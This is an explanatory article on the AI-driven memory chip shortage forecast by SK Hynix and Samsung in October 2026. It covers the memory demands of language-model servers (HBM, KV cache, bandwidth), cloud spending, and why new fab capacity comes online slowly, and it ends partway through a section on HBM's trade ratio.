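# The AI memory shortage and the October 2026 forecasts of SK Hynix and Samsung

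## What SK Hynix and Samsung said in October 2026

SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics, both South Korean, are the two largest makers of memory chips, which store data in computers, phones and data centers. In late October 2026, both companies reported record quarterly results and told investors that the global memory shortage would last for years because demand from AI data centers exceeds what chip factories can produce.

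SK Hynix spoke first, on 28 October. Evertiq's summary of the press release, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), reports that the company expects "demand to exceed supply through 2030". Working from the same release, Nam (2026) wrote in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that the shortage "would likely persist through 2030". The English release from SK hynix (2026) is dated 27 October because it went out at 23:45 UTC, when it was already 28 October in Seoul.

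In its written results on 29 October, Samsung forecast that growth in AI-related memory demand in 2027 would "exceed available industry supply by a wider margin than in 2026", as paraphrased by Baburajan (2026) in *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion*. On that day's conference call, Samsung said that tight supply should continue "in the case of 2028 as well", according to the Korean transcript in 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*. Samsung based that remark on the combined views of market research firms, whereas SK Hynix gave 2030 as its own expectation.

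### Until, into and through

English-language reports differ on whether the shortage will last "until," "into" or "through" 2030, and the choice of word can change the end date by up to twelve months. "Until 2030" may mean that the shortage ends when 2030 begins. "Into 2030" means that it ends sometime during that year, and "through 2030" means that it lasts to the end of December.

Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026) gave the SK Hynix forecast as "until 2030". Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) has "until 2030" in the headline but "through 2030" in the first sentence. Most of this difference probably comes from translation. Korean marks the end of a period with one particle, *kkaji*, which usually includes the year named, and translators render it as either "until" or "through". asiae.co.kr's *[Conference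 Call] SK Hynix* (2025), which covers the company's October 2025 forecast of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory alone, uses both "until 2027" and "through 2027" in a single paragraph.

Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, gave a more precise forecast in August 2026. After a groundbreaking ceremony in Indiana, Kwak told reporters that nobody knows exactly how long the shortage will last, but that the company expected it to run through the end of 2030. Borecraft's blog post *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end* (2026) relays the remark from the Korean news agency Newsis, so the account is second-hand. But it agrees with Evertiq and Nam, and "through 2030" is the safer reading.

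Samsung's 2028 has had the same treatment. After the company's July results, Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reported for the trade paper DIGITIMES that the shortage would "persist through 2028". Gangwar (2026), in *Planning to buy a new phone?*, wrote both "through 2028" and "well into 2028" about the same call. In October 권 opened with *kkaji* and then quoted Samsung using a different phrase, one with no end point in it at all. That quoted sentence puts 2028 inside the shortage and leaves 2029 open. So the two forecasts do not contradict each other: if supply falls short through 2030, it is tight in 2028 too. (The companies' different horizons have their own explanation, which comes later.)

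The wording of the 2027 forecast is also unclear. Baburajan's version compares the growth of demand with supply, which, taken literally, compares a rate with an amount. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) says demand "will far exceed the industry supply compared to 2026". The forecast probably means that the gap between demand and supply will widen. This would match Samsung's position in July, when, according to Chen, it expected a more severe shortage in 2027 than in 2026.

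The forecasts also differ in scope. SK Hynix's covered the whole memory market. Samsung's statement about 2027 was about memory for AI, and 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应仍将紧张* (2026), a Chinese report on the call, applies the 2028 remark to one type of chip, DRAM.

### The memory in a server, a phone and a PC

DRAM is fast working memory. It holds the data the processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower and cheaper, and it keeps its data without power, so computers use it for storage.

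Every PC and phone has both DRAM and NAND flash. In a laptop, DRAM holds the open programs and a NAND drive holds the files. Phones work the same way but use a low-power type of DRAM, LPDDR, to save battery power. Servers, the machines that fill data centers, use DDR5 DRAM beside their main processors and large NAND drives, called enterprise SSDs, for storage. Samsung plans to sell a 256-terabyte enterprise SSD early in 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, a round-up of the October call. That is about 250 times the storage of a well-equipped laptop.

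AI servers also use a third product, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked vertically and placed right beside the AI processor. Data moves between the HBM and the processor much faster than it could from an ordinary memory module. Phones and ordinary PCs contain no HBM. HBM3E was the main generation until 2026, when large-scale sales of HBM4 began. HBM4E follows in 2027, and HBM5 after that. All other DRAM, from server DDR5 to the LPDDR in a phone, is called conventional DRAM.

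HBM production affects phones because HBM and conventional DRAM start out on the same wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory makes many chips at once. A manufacturer that makes more HBM has less wafer space for everything else. Citing the release, 杨 (2026) reports in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* that SK Hynix also plans to sell more LPDDR5, a type of memory used in phones, in modules for AI servers.

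### Wafers, bits and prices

Chipmakers measure the capacity of a factory, or fab, in wafers per month. They measure sales in bits, eight of which make a byte, because customers care about how much data the chips can hold. The number of bits per wafer varies. A finer manufacturing process fits more bits onto each wafer, while HBM yields fewer bits per wafer than conventional DRAM. The industry's "trade ratio" is the number of bits of conventional DRAM that a maker gives up to produce one bit of HBM from the same wafers.

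"Bit growth" is the change in the total capacity shipped, and the average selling price is revenue divided by bits shipped. Revenue is therefore bits multiplied by price, which makes it possible to see where a rise in sales came from. In the third quarter of 2026, 凤凰网 reports, Samsung's DRAM shipments grew by a single-digit percentage over the previous quarter while the average price rose 20%. Suppose that shipments grew by 5%. Revenue from DRAM then rose by

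1.05 × 1.20 − 1 = 26%,

leaving exchange rates aside. Any other single-digit figure gives a result between about 21% and 31%, so price did most of the work. In NAND flash, shipments again grew by a single-digit percentage and the price by almost 10%.

The forecasts use the same units. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that on SK Hynix's call, chief financial officer Woo Hyun Kim forecast 2027 growth in the mid-20s percent for DRAM and the high teens for NAND flash. The Chinese text describes this as growth in the demand that the market can meet. That qualification matters in a shortage because shipments don't include bits that customers want but nobody makes.

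### Who makes memory

Samsung is the largest maker of memory chips, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Samsung reports record quarterly profits on AI boom*, and SK Hynix is second. Together they hold about two-thirds of the global memory market, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *AI's insatiable appetite for chips* (2026).

The two companies' sales allow a rough split of that figure. Samsung's memory business took in 140.7 trillion won in the third quarter, according to 권's round-up, and SK Hynix, which sells little besides memory, took in 104.6 trillion. If their combined 245.3 trillion won is two-thirds of the market, the whole market was about 368 trillion won, of which Samsung had some 38%, SK Hynix some 28%, and everyone else a third. These shares are rough because the two-thirds figure is itself approximate. Samsung's estimated share is nevertheless close to its 38.3% share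 of the DRAM market by value, up from 34.0% in 2025, which 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*, takes from the company's quarterly report.

Micron of the United States is the third big producer and makes both DRAM and NAND flash. Most of the smaller companies make only one of the two. Kioxia of Japan, once Toshiba's memory division, and Sandisk of the United States sell NAND flash. In China, ChangXin Memory Technologies makes DRAM and Yangtze Memory Technologies makes NAND flash. Nanya of Taiwan makes conventional DRAM.

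### What "shortage" means here

Samsung told investors to expect its DRAM shipments to grow by 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter, and its NAND shipments by about 15%. Memory is short even though output is not falling, because customers want to buy more at current prices than the makers can ship.

The shortage has raised prices. According to 박, Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 270% above its 2025 average. Samsung could not respond by running its factories more, as a maker normally would, because its memory lines were already running for 100% of their available hours.

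The other is rationing. Memory makers negotiate with their large customers and decide how much each one gets, rather than relying only on higher prices to reduce demand to match supply. Samsung has sold its entire 2027 supply of HBM at its target prices, and according to 권 its main customers keep asking for more. 董 reported in *三星电话会* that Jaejune Kim, an executive vice president in Samsung's memory business, said in July that nearly every customer wanted a long-term contract and that the company could not meet all the requests from its available capacity.

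The gap between supply and demand is hard to measure. Asked about HBM on the October call, SK Hynix's managers said that customers wanted more than double what the company could supply. They also described its DRAM and HBM capacity as "effectively sold out" through 2029. Both statements come from the seller, and the second counts volumes still under negotiation, which SK Hynix considers very likely to turn into orders. Signed contracts cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers who expect to receive half of what they request also have an obvious reason to request twice as much, so the "more than double" figure is better evidence that there is a shortage of HBM than of its size.

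According to Gangwar, Samsung said in July that orders it could not fill in 2026 would carry over into 2027 and compete with demand from new products. Such a backlog can deepen a shortage even while factories ship more bits every quarter.

The table compares the two companies' October statements. The SK Hynix column is based on 杨 and Ganglani, and the Samsung column on Baburajan, 凤凰网 and 권's two reports.

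| | SK Hynix, 28 October | Samsung, 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| End date | Demand exceeds supply through 2030 | Wider gap in 2027 than in 2026; supply still tight in 2028; no end point given |
| Cause: demand | AI use spreading from a few large companies to ordinary businesses and governments; later, robots and self-driving cars | Race to build AI data centers; spread of personal AI agents |
| Cause: supply | Advanced manufacturing processes getting harder; new fabs slow to build | New fabs slow to build; HBM4E and HBM5 chips larger, with more wiring layers |
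| Long-term contracts | Signed with 14 customers, covering over 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | Signed with 10 customers, in talks with 10 more; aim of 60% to 70% of output |
| Spending in 2027 | Well above 2026, when it plans at least 40 trillion won; size and timing flexible | Expects a large rise in spending overall, too late to add much output in 2028; its own plan for 2026 is 84.4 trillion won |

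## Why AI data centers need so much memory

The demand that SK Hynix and Samsung described in October comes mainly from language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model needs memory for its weights, the numbers set during training, and for its KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text it is processing. The processor has to fetch both again for almost every word the model produces, so the memory must be fast as well as large.

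### One request, step by step

Suppose a user pastes a 75,000-word document into a chatbot and asks for a summary. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. English prose has about four tokens for every three words, so the document becomes roughly 100,000 tokens.

A model's weights are already in memory when a request arrives. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, or 70 GB if the operator rounds each weight to one byte.

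The processor then runs the whole document through the model, a stage called prefill. It can process thousands of tokens in parallel, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory in thousands of calculations. The processor's own speed usually limits this stage.

The model has to write the summary one token at a time, however, because each new token depends on the one before. The processor goes through the weights again for every token, which means moving 140 GB of data from memory to produce about four letters of text. Many recent models use only part of their weights for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. This reduces the data moved but not the storage needed, because the next token may need a different part.

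Training takes more memory per weight than answering requests. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight because the software must also store a correction for the weight and running averages of past corrections. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1,120 GB.

### The size of the KV cache

A language model relates each token to the ones before it. To do this, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers for each token: a key, which determines how strongly later tokens draw on it, and a value, which holds the information that they take from it. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. The server therefore keeps them in memory instead of computing them again, and this store is the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

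2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value × tokens.

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A head is one of several comparisons that a layer runs in parallel, and the head size is the length of each list.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At two bytes per value, each token needs

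2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB. The 100,000 tokens of the document need about 33 GB. The document itself, stored as plain text, would take up less than half a megabyte.

The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and every conversation needs its own. Ten users with documents of this length can share one copy of the weights, but their caches total 328 GB, more than twice the size of the weights. Some newer models compress the cache heavily, so 33 GB is an illustration and not a typical figure for 2026.

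### Why bandwidth limits speed

Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. Because the processor must read the weights and the cache for each new token, a single conversation can never go faster than

tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

The HBM on one of Nvidia's Blackwell processors delivers about 8 terabytes per second. With 140 GB of weights and 33 GB of cache to read for each token, the processor can generate at most about 46 tokens per second (8,000 ÷ 173), however fast it does arithmetic.

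Ordinary server memory would be far too slow for this. On its October call, Samsung described demand for DDR5 that runs at 8,000 megabits per second or more on each data line (黄, 2026, *三星电子财报会实录*). A module with 64 data lines at that speed delivers 64 GB per second, so the same model would need 2.7 seconds for every token. A dozen modules working together would produce between four and five tokens per second.

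Operators use memory bandwidth more efficiently by answering many users at once. The processors then read the weights once per step to compute every user's next token, but they must still read each user's cache separately. The table shows the limits for eight Blackwell processors with a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, when every conversation is 100,000 tokens long.

| Conversations at once | Weights | Caches | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
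|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 GB | 33 GB | 370 | 370 |
| 10 | 140 GB | 328 GB | 137 | 1,368 |
| 50 | 140 GB | 1,638 GB | 36 | 1,800 |

Going from one conversation to ten almost quadruples the total output, but going from ten to fifty adds only about a third, because by then the caches make up 92% of the traffic. Real systems are slower than this because their processors also lose time exchanging data with one another. Once caches make up most of the traffic, an operator that wants to serve more people with long texts has little choice but to buy more HBM or shrink the cache.

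### Agents that run for hours

An agent is a program that uses a language model and tools, such as web search or a code tester, to carry out a task in many steps. Each step adds the tool's output to the text that the model has to process. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the text reaches 100,000 tokens after fifty steps. The agent then needs fifty times as much cache as a short chat of 2,000 tokens, which needs about 0.7 GB.

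Agents also spend a lot of time waiting, for example while software tests run for several minutes. During that time, the server has several options for the idle cache. It can leave the 33 GB in HBM, where they take up room that other users need. It can delete them and run the prefill again later. Prefill takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations for the whole text, not counting the comparisons between tokens. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, that would occupy an expensive processor for 14 seconds. The server can also copy the cache to cheaper memory and fetch it back when the tests finish. A fast new enterprise SSD reads about 28 GB per second, so it could return the cache in a little over a second.

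The cache does not keep growing for as long as the agent runs, because every model has a maximum text length and agent software often replaces old steps with a short summary. Longer runs add to demand mainly because the model processes more tokens and the servers have to keep more data. In 董's transcript of the October call, SK Hynix's chief financial officer, Woo Hyun Kim, said that AI now plans complex tasks and works on them for long periods with several tools, and that this is sharply increasing the volume of data that servers generate, move and store. Kim added that demand across the memory industry had grown well beyond initial expectations as a result.

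### From HBM to server memory and storage drives

HBM is the fastest and scarcest memory in an AI server. A cache that does not fit in HBM can move to the main processor's DRAM, which is slower but easier to expand, and from there to an enterprise SSD.

The tools that agents use also add to demand for conventional servers. A web search or a software test runs on a conventional processor, which needs DDR5 but not HBM. This would explain why Samsung, according to 黄, said the spread of agents had raised demand for memory modules and drives in conventional servers as well as AI servers.

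SK Hynix's shipments fit this account. 董 reports that the company's server DDR5 shipments grew by more than 40% in the third quarter over the previous quarter, while its total DRAM shipments grew by only about 10%. If server DDR5 already made up more than a quarter of the company's DRAM bits, that growth alone would have raised the total by more than 10%, so shipments of its other DRAM must have fallen.

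SK Hynix is selling low-power memory modules, called SOCAMM, for AI servers. They hold LPDDR5, the type of memory used in phones, on a small replaceable board. They use less electricity than standard server modules, but they also put data centers in direct competition with phone makers for the same type of chip.

AI data centers may also need more storage drives, though this argument is the newest and has less evidence behind it. SK Hynix argued on the call that HBM and DRAM are too expensive and too limited in capacity to hold all of the fast-growing caches, which opens a new use for SSDs, according to the summary in 刘's *SK海力士财报会实录* (2026). *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]* (권 and 박, 2026) names two products that the company is preparing for this use, SALT-KV and CMM Hybrid. They are part of a plan to combine software that spreads data over several kinds of memory with hybrid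 memory that connects through CXL, a standard link between processors and extra memory. SK Hynix sees an opportunity here, but its shipments do not yet show it. The company's NAND volume fell slightly in the third quarter, as it concentrated on more valuable drives for data centers.

Samsung gave firmer evidence when it told investors that cloud services offering personal AI agents had set off a surge in storage demand. It also reported many additional orders for QLC drives, which store four bits in each memory cell and so cost less per terabyte. These drives may not be holding caches, because personal agents also have to store users' files and records of past work, which are better suited to cheap, slower drives than caches are. But the drives have enough capacity for either use. The 256-terabyte drive Samsung plans for 2027 could hold about 7,800 caches of 33 GB each.

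### What the cloud companies are spending

Woo Hyun Kim backed SK Hynix's forecast with figures about its customers. Citing unnamed market research firms, Kim said cloud companies' capital spending would grow by more than 60% in 2027 and their secured power capacity by more than 100%. Kim said the market for AI data-center infrastructure would then keep growing by about 40% a year until 2030, but gave no source for that figure.

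The spending figure probably comes from TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that tracks the memory industry. Two weeks before the call, TrendForce forecast that nine large cloud companies would spend more than $957 billion in 2026, up 106% from 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up another 60%. 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026) lists the nine as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

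TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 from a 50% increase to 60%. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) gives three reasons: TrendForce expects complete servers to cost more, shortages of parts are driving up suppliers' quotes, and some suppliers want payment in advance. These reasons imply that the cloud companies will pay more for each machine and pay sooner, but not that they will install more machines.

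This makes the 60% weaker evidence of demand than it looks. Memory is one of the parts in short supply, so its rising price is one reason cloud spending is growing. The spending that SK Hynix cites as proof of demand therefore partly reflects its own price increases.

Memory's share of major cloud companies' capital spending is hard to estimate. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put the share of DRAM and NAND flash at 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe because it implies that cloud companies would cut all their other capital spending by 9% during a construction boom. If total spending in 2025 is set at 100, TrendForce's August growth rates of 98% and then 50% bring it to 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Memory spending would then rise from 93 to 202, while spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall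 from 105 to 95.

TrendForce's October forecast casts more doubt on the August estimate of 68%. TrendForce expects the AI servers sold in 2027 to be worth nearly $920 billion, or about 81% of the value of all servers, which puts the whole server market at roughly $1.14 trillion. But the August estimate implies $1.02 trillion of memory (68% of $1.5 trillion). If all that memory went into servers, it would leave about a tenth of their value for the processors and every other part. The August estimate may include memory that customers buy well ahead of need, or it may be too high. It is safer to conclude that memory is taking a fast-growing share of cloud budgets than to rely on the 68%.

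The total has better support. *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), published in August by the credit rating firm S&P Global Ratings, projects more than $1.3 trillion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies. TrendForce's August growth rates imply a similar figure for 2027, almost $1.4 trillion, although the two forecasts may not cover the same companies.

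S&P Global Ratings also expects negative free operating cash flow at the six largest cloud companies in both 2026 and 2027. Their operations would bring in less cash than they spend on investment, and they would have to cover the difference from savings or borrowing. They already rely increasingly on debt and leases. According to 刘's summary, SK Hynix responded to doubts about whether the spending can last by saying that the cloud companies' AI businesses already have revenue, orders and paying users. That response concerns demand for AI services. The cash-flow forecast raises a separate risk, since a company with plenty of customers may still have to slow its building if lenders become cautious.

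Kim's 40% a year is a forecast of money, not of memory chips. Over the four years from 2026 to 2030, growth at that rate would multiply the market by

1.4⁴ = 3.8.

If the market grew by 60% in 2027, in line with cloud spending, it would need to grow by only about 34% a year after that to reach the forecast size in 2030. So the forecast allows for some slowdown. It doesn't show how many more bits data centers will need, because rising prices could also account for part of the growth.

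### Power capacity

Kim's figure for power is harder to trace than the one for spending. The closest published estimate is for a different quantity, the installed power capacity of the world's data centers. In May, TrendForce (2026) put this at about 155 gigawatts in 2026, up 29% from 2025, which implies an increase of about 35 gigawatts.

Installed capacity is what data centers already have in place. Secured capacity usually also includes power for sites that a company has yet to build, so it can double in a year while the number of working servers grows much more slowly. (The Chinese translations of the call differ on the wording, and one uses "approved" capacity.) Kim's figure also covers only cloud companies, while TrendForce's covers all data centers. Kim's 100% indicates how much the cloud companies intend to build, and some of those sites won't need memory until later years.

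A company that has secured its power may still finish its buildings late. SK Hynix said in July that physical limits, such as power supply and data-center construction, could affect investment, though it expected spending to hold up beyond 2027 (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "인프라 투자, 내년 이후에도 견조…HBM·D램·낸드 수요 확대*). Investors have been less confident. According to Ganglani, fears of a slowdown, caused partly by bottlenecks in data-center construction, helped push SK Hynix's shares more than 50% below their mid-year peak by late October.

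Delays in building data centers matter for the memory forecasts because cloud companies do not yet need memory for servers they have nowhere to install. The delays would postpone demand more than reduce it, as long as the companies kept to their plans.

### The data-center share of memory sales

By TrendForce's figures, the nine cloud companies will spend about $450 billion on memory in 2026 (47% of $957 billion). This allows a rough estimate of how much of the world's memory goes to data centers.

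SK Hynix's sales can be used to estimate the size of the whole memory market. The company took in 236.5 trillion won in the first nine months of 2026, according to 권 and 박. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 341 trillion won. SK Hynix has about 28% of the market, by the earlier estimate from the two companies' third-quarter sales. The whole market would therefore be about 1,200 trillion won, or close to $900 billion at the late-October exchange rate, and the nine cloud companies would account for half of it.

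The estimate of one half could be too high or too low. The nine companies' share would be smaller if the 47% is too high, as the 68% for 2027 appears to be, or if a strong fourth quarter makes the market larger. But ordinary businesses and governments also buy servers, and Samsung expects leading AI developers to invest in their own data centers in 2027. Including these buyers would raise the data-center share above that of the nine companies.

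The estimate is also a share of spending, not of bits. HBM costs more per bit than the memory in a phone or a laptop, so data centers' share of the world's memory capacity is smaller than their half of the spending.

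## Why memory output rises slowly

A memory maker can ship more bits in two ways: by processing more wafers, or by fitting more bits onto each one. The two effects multiply:

growth in bits = (1 + growth in wafers) × (1 + growth in bits per wafer) − 1.

With 10% more wafers and 14% more bits on each, output rises by about 25%.

Samsung's memory lines are already running full time, so extra wafers have to come from new clean rooms, which take years to build. Finer manufacturing processes are bringing smaller gains in output per wafer, and the move to HBM offsets some of those gains.

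### From a decision to saleable chips

Before building a fab, a company needs land, permits and electricity. A large fab can use as much power as a city, so the grid operator may have to build new lines to it. This stage can take less than a year on a site the company already uses, but several years on a new one. Micron announced a group of fabs near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022. In September 2025, it was still working with state and federal authorities towards preparing the ground. It broke ground in January 2026, according to *$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), a transcript of its June call with investors. SK Hynix chose Yongin, south of Seoul, for a new complex in 2019 and started building the first fab there in 2025.

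The building's shell usually takes one to two years to construct. Its floors have to be very stiff, because the machines print features thousands of times thinner than a hair and even slight vibration spoils the pattern. Fitting out the clean room with air filters and pipes for ultrapure water, gases and chemicals takes roughly another six months to a year. Makers can save time by finishing one part of the building first.

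A fab then needs hundreds of machines, and memory makers may wait a year or more for some of them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Technicians need several months to install and calibrate the first set of machines, and the memory maker adds more as it raises output.

Engineers then run test wafers to qualify the new line. A DRAM wafer takes about three months to pass through several hundred process steps, so engineers may wait that long to see the full effect of a change. Large customers also test sample chips in their own equipment before ordering in volume.

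Even then, many of the chips on each wafer may not work. The share that works, called the yield, normally starts low and rises as engineers find the causes of defects. A fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month at a yield of 60% produces about as many good chips as one that processes 33,000 at 90%. A new fab's bit output can therefore keep growing for some time after the fab has filled up with machines. Micron's new fabs usually make a significant contribution only several quarters after their first output, according to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese transcript of Micron's September call.

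These stages overlap, but together they take about three years on an existing site and often much longer on a new one. Micron expects the first wafers from New York in 2030, almost eight years after it announced the project.

### The main projects

SK Hynix's M15X, in the South Korean city of Cheongju, is close to the best case for adding capacity quickly, because it extends an existing fab, M15, and has land, power and an experienced workforce next door. It costs more than 20 trillion won, according to TrendForce. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had opened M15X early, after two years of construction, and was moving in the first machines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*. The whole building was due to be finished at the end of that year. Production began in 2026, and 杨 reports that SK Hynix plans to reach full capacity by the end of the year, mainly to make more HBM4. That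 would be about three years after construction began.

The next site is Yongin. 董 reports that SK Hynix listed the ramp-up of its first fab there among its reasons for spending more in 2027. The company is also planning another fab, M17, in Cheongju. According to 권, it is building the shells at both sites earlier than planned but will open the clean rooms in stages.

Samsung's main memory site is Pyeongtaek, also south of Seoul. The company stopped work on its fifth fab there, P5, in early 2024, while still recovering from a slump in memory prices. It restarted the project in November 2025 and planned to begin operations in 2028. The pause helps explain why Samsung has so little spare clean-room space now, because a maker that stops building fabs during a slump will lack them a few years later, even if demand has recovered.

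Micron has the most published dates. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) and 鲍 give most of its dates in the table, and the June transcript adds details about Tongluo, Taiwan.

| Project | First output | Details |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | 2026 | Full capacity by the end of 2026; HBM4 |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first fab | Ramp-up in 2027 | New site |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | 2028, as planned in November 2025 | Existing site |
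| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan | Significant shipments from mid-2027 | Existing fab that Micron bought; second clean room under construction |
| Micron ID1, Idaho | Mid-2027 | DRAM |
| Micron ID2, Idaho | Late 2028 | DRAM |
| Micron expansion in Japan | Late 2028 | DRAM; space for converting to finer processes |
| Micron Singapore | Second half of 2028 | NAND flash |
| Micron New York, first fab | 2030 | DRAM; new site |

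The later stages take a long time on their own. At Tongluo, Micron avoided the permits and most of the construction by buying a finished building with about 300,000 square feet of usable space. In June 2026, it still expected to wait about a year for significant shipments.

Record memory prices have done little to speed up construction. In September 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from ID1 in the second half of 2027. By June 2026, after its revenue had more than quadrupled in a year, it expected them in the middle of 2027, a few months earlier at most. Micron blamed the slow pace of new fabs on long construction times, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, permits and the need for more energy infrastructure. A memory maker can't remove most of these obstacles by paying more.

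HBM also needs packaging plants, where the makers stack and package the finished chips. Micron expects the first output from a new HBM packaging plant in Singapore in early 2027, and SK Hynix is building a packaging plant in Indiana. These plants can relieve a shortage of packaging capacity, but they don't produce wafers.

### Capital spending

Samsung plans to spend 84.4 trillion won (about $64 billion) on buildings and equipment in 2026, including 76.8 trillion won for its chip division. Both figures are about 60% higher than in 2025, when Samsung spent 52.7 trillion won in total and 47.5 trillion won on chips, according to its *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* (2026).

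Only part of the 76.8 trillion won is for memory. The chip division also makes processors for other companies, and part of the money is going into a new fab for that business in Taylor, Texas. Samsung did not give a separate figure for memory in its breakdown.

Much of the spending also comes too late to affect output in 2026. According to 黄, Samsung spent 29 trillion won in the third quarter, 12.2 trillion more than in the second, and 56.9 trillion in the first nine months. That leaves 27.5 trillion for the fourth quarter, so two-thirds of the year's spending falls in the second half.

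Samsung said its 2025 chip spending went into finer processes and upgrades to existing lines, but in 2026 it cited new fabs as a reason for spending more on memory. An upgrade can raise output within months, while a new fab takes years of spending before it adds any.

SK Hynix has also raised its planned spending for 2026, to somewhere in the high 40 trillions of won, according to an August research note from S&P Global (2026). At the end of September it had 98.7 trillion won in cash net of debt, about twice that amount, so a lack of money is not holding it back.

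Micron spent $7.1 billion in the quarter to May 2026. It expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year, which began in September 2026, and more in the second half. Most of the increase will pay for buildings, and the new clean-room space will become available from late 2028. Chen (2026) reports in *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* that the company plans to invest more than $250 billion in American fabs and technology through 2035.

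Samsung expects its capital spending to rise sharply again in 2027, but it said on its October call that the increase could add little to its bit output in 2028. 권 reports that Samsung attributed this to the long wait between starting a fab and producing wafers.

Micron's schedule for its ID2 fab supports this argument as it applies to new buildings. Micron had begun designing ID2 by September 2025 and expects the fab's first wafers in late 2028, just over three years later. On the same schedule, a fab whose design began in early 2027 would produce its first wafers in 2030.

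The argument is weaker for spending on machines. SK Hynix moved the first equipment into M15X in October 2025 and plans to fill the fab within about fourteen months. Money spent on machines in early 2027 could therefore increase output in 2028 if a clean room were ready for them, and Yongin may provide some of that space. Samsung's claim is about the extra spending, so output can still grow in 2028 from fabs that the makers paid for earlier. Micron said in June that it expected the industry's supply to improve gradually that year.

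### Smaller gains from finer processes

Makers can also raise output without building a new fab by converting an existing line to a process that makes smaller memory cells. Each DRAM cell stores one bit, so smaller cells fit more bits on the same wafer. SK Hynix is now expanding its "1c" process, the sixth generation in a series that began at just under 20 nanometers. Micron calls its equivalent "1-gamma".

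Each generation is harder to produce than the last. A smaller capacitor still has to hold enough charge for the chip to read the bit reliably, so makers build it taller as they make it narrower. They also use more EUV steps to print the finer patterns. The extra steps need more machines, which take up clean-room space.

A simple example shows the effect. Suppose a new process fits 25% more bits onto a wafer but needs 10% more clean-room space for each wafer it processes per month. The same building can then handle only 1 ÷ 1.10 = 91% as many wafers, and its output of bits rises by

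1.25 ÷ 1.10 − 1 = 14%.

The maker also loses some production while it replaces machines and brings the new process up to a good yield. These losses help explain Micron's expansion in Japan, which provides space for converting to finer processes. Part of the industry's new clean-room space will only make up for wafers that makers would otherwise lose.

SK Hynix made the same point when analysts asked about the risk of building too much. According to 권, it said that supply does not rise in proportion to investment or the number of new fabs, because high-performance products need more resources while finer processes can add less output. The company has an interest in calming fears of a glut, but Micron described the same trend in June. For decades, finer processes had mostly lowered the average cost of a DRAM bit, but Micron said it expected that cost to rise from current levels, partly because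 of new fabs and more complex products.

A different cell design could bring a larger gain. Engineers measure the area of a DRAM cell in units of F², where F is the size of the smallest feature the process can print. Current cells take up 6F². Standing the transistor upright can reduce this to 4F², which would fit up to 50% more cells into the same area (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5), although the chip's control circuits would not shrink by as much. A further step, 3D DRAM, would stack cells in layers. 권 and 박 report that SK Hynix is developing both designs while improving the 6F² design as far as it can. Neither new design is likely to add many bits in 2027.

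NAND flash cells are already stacked, and makers add bits by adding layers. SK Hynix's newest NAND has 321 layers, 35% more than the 238 in the previous generation. The company plans to use the new process for more than half of its NAND capacity in South Korea by the end of 2026. But wafers with more layers take longer to process. According to Micron, some makers have also converted NAND clean rooms to DRAM, which leaves less space for making NAND.

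### The trade ratio

HBM yields fewer bits per wafer partly because its chips are larger than conventional ones of the same capacity. They need room for thousands of vertical connections through the silicon and for the circuits of a very wide data link. Makers also lose more chips when they stack them, because one bad chip or joint can ruin the whole stack. If each chip has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, a stack of twelve has only about an 89% chance (0.99¹²).

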